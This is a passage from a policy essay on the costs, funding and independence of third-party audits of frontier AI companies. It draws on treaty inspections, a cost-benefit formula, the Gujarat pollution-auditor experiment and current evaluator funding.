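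When evidence is withheld, auditors can also respond more mildly than by presuming guilt. Financial auditors who can't get enough evidence may qualify their opinion or decline to give one. Similarly, the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets its board report a country to the UN Security Council when the agency can't verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The board did this in 1993 after North Korea refused a special inspection, without having to prove that any material had been diverted.

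An AI auditor could respond proportionately when a company withholds evidence. If the company has a good reason and offers an adequate alternative, the auditor can reach its normal conclusion. If the reason is good but no alternative exists, the auditor should exclude the subject from its conclusion, or give no verdict if the missing evidence is essential. The auditor should infer that the withheld evidence is unfavorable only if the request was relevant and the company could have met it safely but refused. The company should first have a chance to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits in general.

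OpenAI's refusal to open Slack to its assessors would not meet that test by itself. A company's messages contain personal and legal matters, and many honest firms would refuse general access. Without that access, the assessors can't claim to know what staff were telling one another. But Apollo could ask for only the messages about one monitoring failure and offer to read them on site with private details removed. If OpenAI then provided neither the messages nor another way to answer Apollo's question, readers would have good reason to suspect that the messages were damaging.

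## What do audits cost, and who should pay?

Deeper access makes audits more informative and more expensive. The fees are small compared with the audited companies' revenue, but they are only part of the cost. The benefit is much harder to estimate.

### Fees and budgets

The best available estimates of what AI audits cost come from Brundage and colleagues, who offer them "with very high uncertainty". An audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest assurance level, AAL-1, and $1 million or more at AAL-2. Audits at the two highest levels, which involve continuous access and specialised technical checks, could cost several million dollars a year. These are forecasts by people who promote audits, and nobody has yet carried out an audit at the higher levels.

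The treaty figures in the table are approximate yearly budgets from the mid-2020s divided by the number of visits. The IAEA's regular budget provides about €160 million a year for nuclear verification, and the agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities. The OPCW spends roughly €30–35 million a year on verification and inspections, and carried out 229 inspections in 2024.

| Type of check | Approximate cost |
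|---|---|
| One IAEA verification activity | €53,000 |
| One OPCW inspection | €130,000–150,000 |
| AAL-1 audit | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 audit | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit | Several million dollars a year |
| Yearly financial audit of a large American listed company | Often $10 million or more; about $100 million at the biggest banks |

The treaty averages include the cost of laboratories, cameras, analysts and office staff as well as the visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the OPCW's inspectorate at about 100 people and inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so their pay alone would come to between $35,000 and $57,000 per inspection. Treaty inspections are also cheap because inspectors repeat similar visits at similar sites, while an AI auditor may have to design new tests for each model.

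An AAL-2 audit costs about as much as six chemical inspections but far less than the financial audit of a large company. The smallest developer covered by the Illinois act has yearly revenue of a little over $500 million, so a $1 million audit would cost about 0.2 per cent of that and a $5 million audit about 1 per cent.

Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusable equipment to lower these costs. But they add that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel out the savings.

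### Costs outside the fee

The developer's own staff have to answer questions, prepare records and set up secure access. Senior machine-learning engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. An audit that takes one month of work from each of 12 such engineers would cost the company $500,000 to $3 million in pay.

Auditors also need computing power. In the hypothetical training inspection described earlier, re-running half a per cent of the training took 1,000 chips about 17 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $800,000, nearly as much as the low estimate for a whole AAL-2 audit.

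Some tests need expensive materials. An evaluator quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) wanted to test how well models exploit zero-days, which are unpublished software vulnerabilities. He said he would have to buy information about them on the exploit market and bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so ten would cost at least as much as a typical AAL-1 audit.

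A delayed release can cost more than any of these. If a product would bring in $1 billion a year, a two-week delay postpones about $38 million of sales. Most customers may buy later, but if the company loses a tenth of those sales, the delay costs $3.8 million. Audits during training, or on a regular schedule unconnected with releases, would avoid much of this cost.

The cost of a possible leak is harder to estimate. If an audit adds a 0.1 per cent chance of losing secrets worth $2 billion, the expected cost of a leak is $2 million. Nobody has published a measured rate of leaks from AI audits, so the 0.1 per cent is a guess.

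Finally, too few people can do the work. An AI engineer earns roughly four to 40 times as much as a treaty inspector, based on pay ranges from Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months, which amounts to two person-years of work. That work would cost about $260,000 at the top of the inspectors' pay range, $1 million at the bottom of the engineers' range and $6 million at the top. Evaluators don't necessarily pay engineers' market rates, but the gap helps explain why estimates of audit costs are so uncertain.

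More money does not immediately produce more auditors. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports chief executive Beth Barnes as saying that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. If every developer has to hire an auditor at the same time, some of the money will go to higher pay for the same small group of people. An evaluator who spends four months on a routine audit also can't spend those months investigating an incident or developing better tests.

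### When is an audit worth its cost?

Suppose that an audit programme costs C in total and that the accident or misuse it is meant to prevent would cause a loss of L. The programme is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than

C / L

With C = $5 million and L = $10 billion, this is 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points. A programme that lowered the yearly probability of the loss from 1 per cent to 0.94 per cent would pay for itself.

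This formula doesn't include the number of findings. An auditor might report 40 errors in a company's records, none of which could have contributed to a serious loss. An audit that finds nothing might still be worth the money if the company took more care because it knew the auditor was coming. If the prospect of an audit lowered the probability of the $10 billion loss from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, the audit would be worth $10 million even if the auditors found nothing.

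Findings matter when they lead someone to prevent a loss. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that a company has a fault that will cause the $10 billion loss unless someone fixes it. An audit has a 30 per cent chance of finding such a fault, and the company fixes half of the faults found in time. The audit then lowers the probability of the loss by

0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0015

or 0.15 percentage points, which is worth $15 million a year. This is three times the programme's cost, although auditors would find such a fault only about once in 330 years. If the detection probability were 5 per cent instead of 30, the benefit would be $2.5 million and the programme would fail the test. A long series of clean results is compatible with either case, so counting findings can't tell them apart.

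An audit programme can also pass the test as a whole even when one more audit would fail it. Suppose a company is considering five audits a year, which cost $1 million each, and each audit after the first reduces the probability of a $10 billion loss by half as much as the one before.

| Audit | Reduction in the probability of loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 percentage points | $4.8 million |
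| 2 | 0.024 | $2.4 million |
| 3 | 0.012 | $1.2 million |
| 4 | 0.006 | $0.6 million |
| 5 | 0.003 | $0.3 million |
| All five | 0.093 | $9.3 million |

The whole programme costs $5 million and is worth $9.3 million. But the last two audits cost $2 million and are worth only $0.9 million, so the company should hold only the first three. For the same reason, inspecting less often after clean results can save money, provided that inspections remain frequent enough to deter violations. The value of another audit can also rise abruptly when the company develops a new class of model. The first audit of that class could be worth more than all the others, even if a fourth audit of a familiar model might be a waste of money.

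The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss. The table shows the reduction in probability needed to justify a $5 million programme and one that costs $25 million once delays and staff time are included.

| Possible loss (L) | Reduction needed if C = $5 million | Reduction needed if C = $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| $1 billion | 0.5 | 2.5 |
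| $10 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| $100 billion | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Nobody has a reliable estimate of L for a failure of frontier AI, so supporters of audits can make almost any programme look worthwhile by assuming a large enough loss. If L is $100 billion, an audit needs to reduce the probability of a loss by only 0.005 percentage points, which is too small to measure. An audit could also raise the probability by more than that if it makes employees and journalists less vigilant or gives a thief another way in, and the larger L is, the more harm such an increase would do.

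No one has measured how much audits reduce AI risks, but the workplace inspections in California, which reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent, allow a rough break-even estimate. If audits reduced the probability of a $10 billion loss by the same proportion, a $5 million programme would pay for itself wherever the probability without audits was above about 0.53 per cent a year. However, there is no particular reason to expect the same reduction, because AI auditors, unlike factory inspectors, often look for unfamiliar hazards.

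Even a programme that passes the test may not be the best use of the money. A company might reduce the risk more by spending the $5 million on better monitoring or on protecting its models from theft. Outside audits have to offer something that those measures don't, such as independence from managers who want to release the model.

A developer has less reason to pay for audits than society does, because much of the harm from a cyberattack or a biological weapon would fall on other people. If a developer expected to bear only 5 per cent of a $10 billion loss, it would count the loss as $500 million, and a $5 million audit programme would need to lower the probability of that loss by one percentage point before the company would buy it voluntarily. This is 20 times the reduction that would justify the programme for society as a whole. Left to themselves, companies will therefore buy too few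 audits, which is an argument for requiring audits by law or paying for them in some other way.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

A company that must buy an audit may still prefer a lenient auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best evidence on this problem, from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. This experiment is separate from the team's study of extra pollution inspections, which involved the same regulator.

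Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Competition had also pushed many fees below the cost of taking proper measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 factories at random into two groups. The 240 factories in the comparison group continued to hire their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

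- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. The fee covered the cost of measuring pollution and left a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff carried out back-checks, which meant returning to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and measuring the same pollutants again.
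- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the back-checks earned more.

In the comparison group, which kept the ordinary audit system, back-checks found that 59 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Auditors had reported only 7 per cent. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that they were often inventing acceptable numbers rather than making random errors.

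Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked for factories in both groups, and they reported more accurately under the new rules, when their pay and future work no longer depended on the factory. The improvement therefore can't be explained just by better auditors taking part.

Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation is a measure of how much readings vary between factories). Most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters, which had the most reason to expect a penalty if the regulator received accurate reports.

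This is unusually strong evidence, because the researchers chose at random which factories got the reforms and measured pollution independently of the auditors. But they introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A government that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

The experiment also relied on measurements that a second person could repeat. Another team could similarly rerun a random sample of an AI auditor's tests, but it could not check a judgement about a company's safety culture this way. Gujarat also had enough auditors to make random assignment easy. If only three organisations can examine a model's internal workings and two of them have a conflict of interest, only one is eligible and random assignment is impossible.

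### How AI evaluators are funded now

The leading AI evaluators have avoided some of Gujarat's problems by refusing payment. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, and took none from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. It relies mainly on donations and gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It rejects donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

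The amounts involved have grown quickly. A CNBC report of October 2026, republished as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), puts METR's new commitments at around $71 million over six months. METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The figures are not directly comparable, because donors may pay commitments over several years. METR's *november 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its three main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

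CNBC also reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform in particular industries, raised $40 million in August and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. Its investors will eventually want a return, so it needs paying customers in a way that METR does not.

METR's independence has limits. AI companies let it use their models for free. METR describes this support as significant, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw it. Some critics also doubt METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's employees and investors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* names David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as one of these critics. Donors can also lose interest, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Donations are therefore a good way to start a field of independent evaluators,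 but a weak basis for yearly audits required by law.

Anthropic has also chosen to pay an evaluator directly. In September 2026 it announced that Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, would test its models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts the expected investment at $1 billion or more each from Anthropic and Accenture over five years. The combined average is at least $400 million a year, far above any estimate for a single audit, but the money is for building capacity in the whole area, not just for auditing Anthropic. If auditing Anthropic alone cost that much, the audits would have to lower the yearly probability of a $10 billion loss by at least four percentage points to be worth it.

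Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and says it pays evaluators directly because the work is urgent. In the long term, it wants pooled or government funding.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on the independence of evaluators. The Straits Times reported their minimum conditions as being that AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so whether it meets these conditions depends partly on how much of that work involves Anthropic.

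The ban on payment for favourable findings is sensible but does not address the main problem in Gujarat, where factories could hire a different auditor the following year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to ask, "Is my business going to dry up?" A fixed fee does not remove this worry if the company decides whether to renew the contract.

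### Levies, pools and insurers

The Illinois act lets the company choose its auditor. AVERI, the non-profit that promotes AI audits, endorsed the bill, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Brundage, who leads AVERI, and his co-authors would require payment from a source other than the company only for AAL-3 and above. For AAL-2 they propose weaker protections, such as cooling-off periods, published terms of engagement and a requirement that auditors earn their revenue from several clients. These would help, but auditors will find it hard to have many clients when there are only a few frontier developers.

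*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, by Koivula and Tlaie (2025), illustrates the danger with Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie add that assessors may own shares in AI companies they used to work for, which they often can't sell for some time. Paying audit fees centrally would not remove this conflict of interest, so auditors would still need to disclose their investments and avoid auditing companies in which they have a stake.

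A levy would separate payment from the choice of auditor. All developers above a certain size would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to revenue, and a public body would use it to hire auditors. At 0.1 per cent, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000, enough for an AAL-1 audit, and one with $10 billion would pay $10 million. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, and the members of the IAEA and the OPCW pay for inspections through their contributions, without choosing the inspectors.

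Public control of the money creates another risk, because a government that dislikes audits can cut their budget. The OPCW, for example, can carry out only as many inspections as its members fund. A law could protect an AI audit fund by fixing the levy and the minimum number of audits, as the Illinois act already fixes the interval between audits.

Companies could also run a pool themselves. This would be quicker to set up, but the largest contributors might jointly control the choice of auditors instead of each choosing its own. The pool would be more credible if an outside body selected the auditors and no contributor could withdraw its money after a bad report.

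Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they pay when something goes wrong. Koivula and Tlaie describe how a fatal boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865 led more than 20 business owners to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German organisations that now inspect products such as cars and medical devices. An AI insurer could charge less to a developer that passed a thorough audit.

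But an insurer cares only about losses it would have to cover. If a policy paid at most $500 million towards a $10 billion loss, the insurer would have little reason to pay for audits that prevent the rest. Some insurers would rather exclude AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide on those requests and to buy AI only from developers with explicit insurance for these risks. Insurers could supplement a levy, but they learned which boiler inspections worked because explosions were frequent, and they have no such record for AI catastrophes.

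Licensing could make all these arrangements safer. The policy non-profit Fathom proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to check AI companies. In July 2026 two members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, introduced a bill that includes the idea, and CNBC reported that California's governor had signed laws creating a framework for such organisations and a registry of AI auditors. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, warned that without government oversight evaluators might resort to "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their clients. The government could withdraw the licence of an auditor that did this, but only if somebody checked the auditor's work.

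A state with a registry could copy most of the Gujarat system without spending much public money. Each developer would pay a fixed fee into a fund, and the state would draw a qualified auditor at random from the registry. A second team would then back-check the audit by repeating some of the work. If the audit cost $1 million and the back-check cost a tenth as much, the back-check would add $100,000 to the bill. Developers would object to giving an auditor they had not chosen access to their secrets, so every firm on the registry would have to meet strict security standards beforehand. A developer could reject an auditor for a proven conflict of interest, but not for having a reputation for finding problems.
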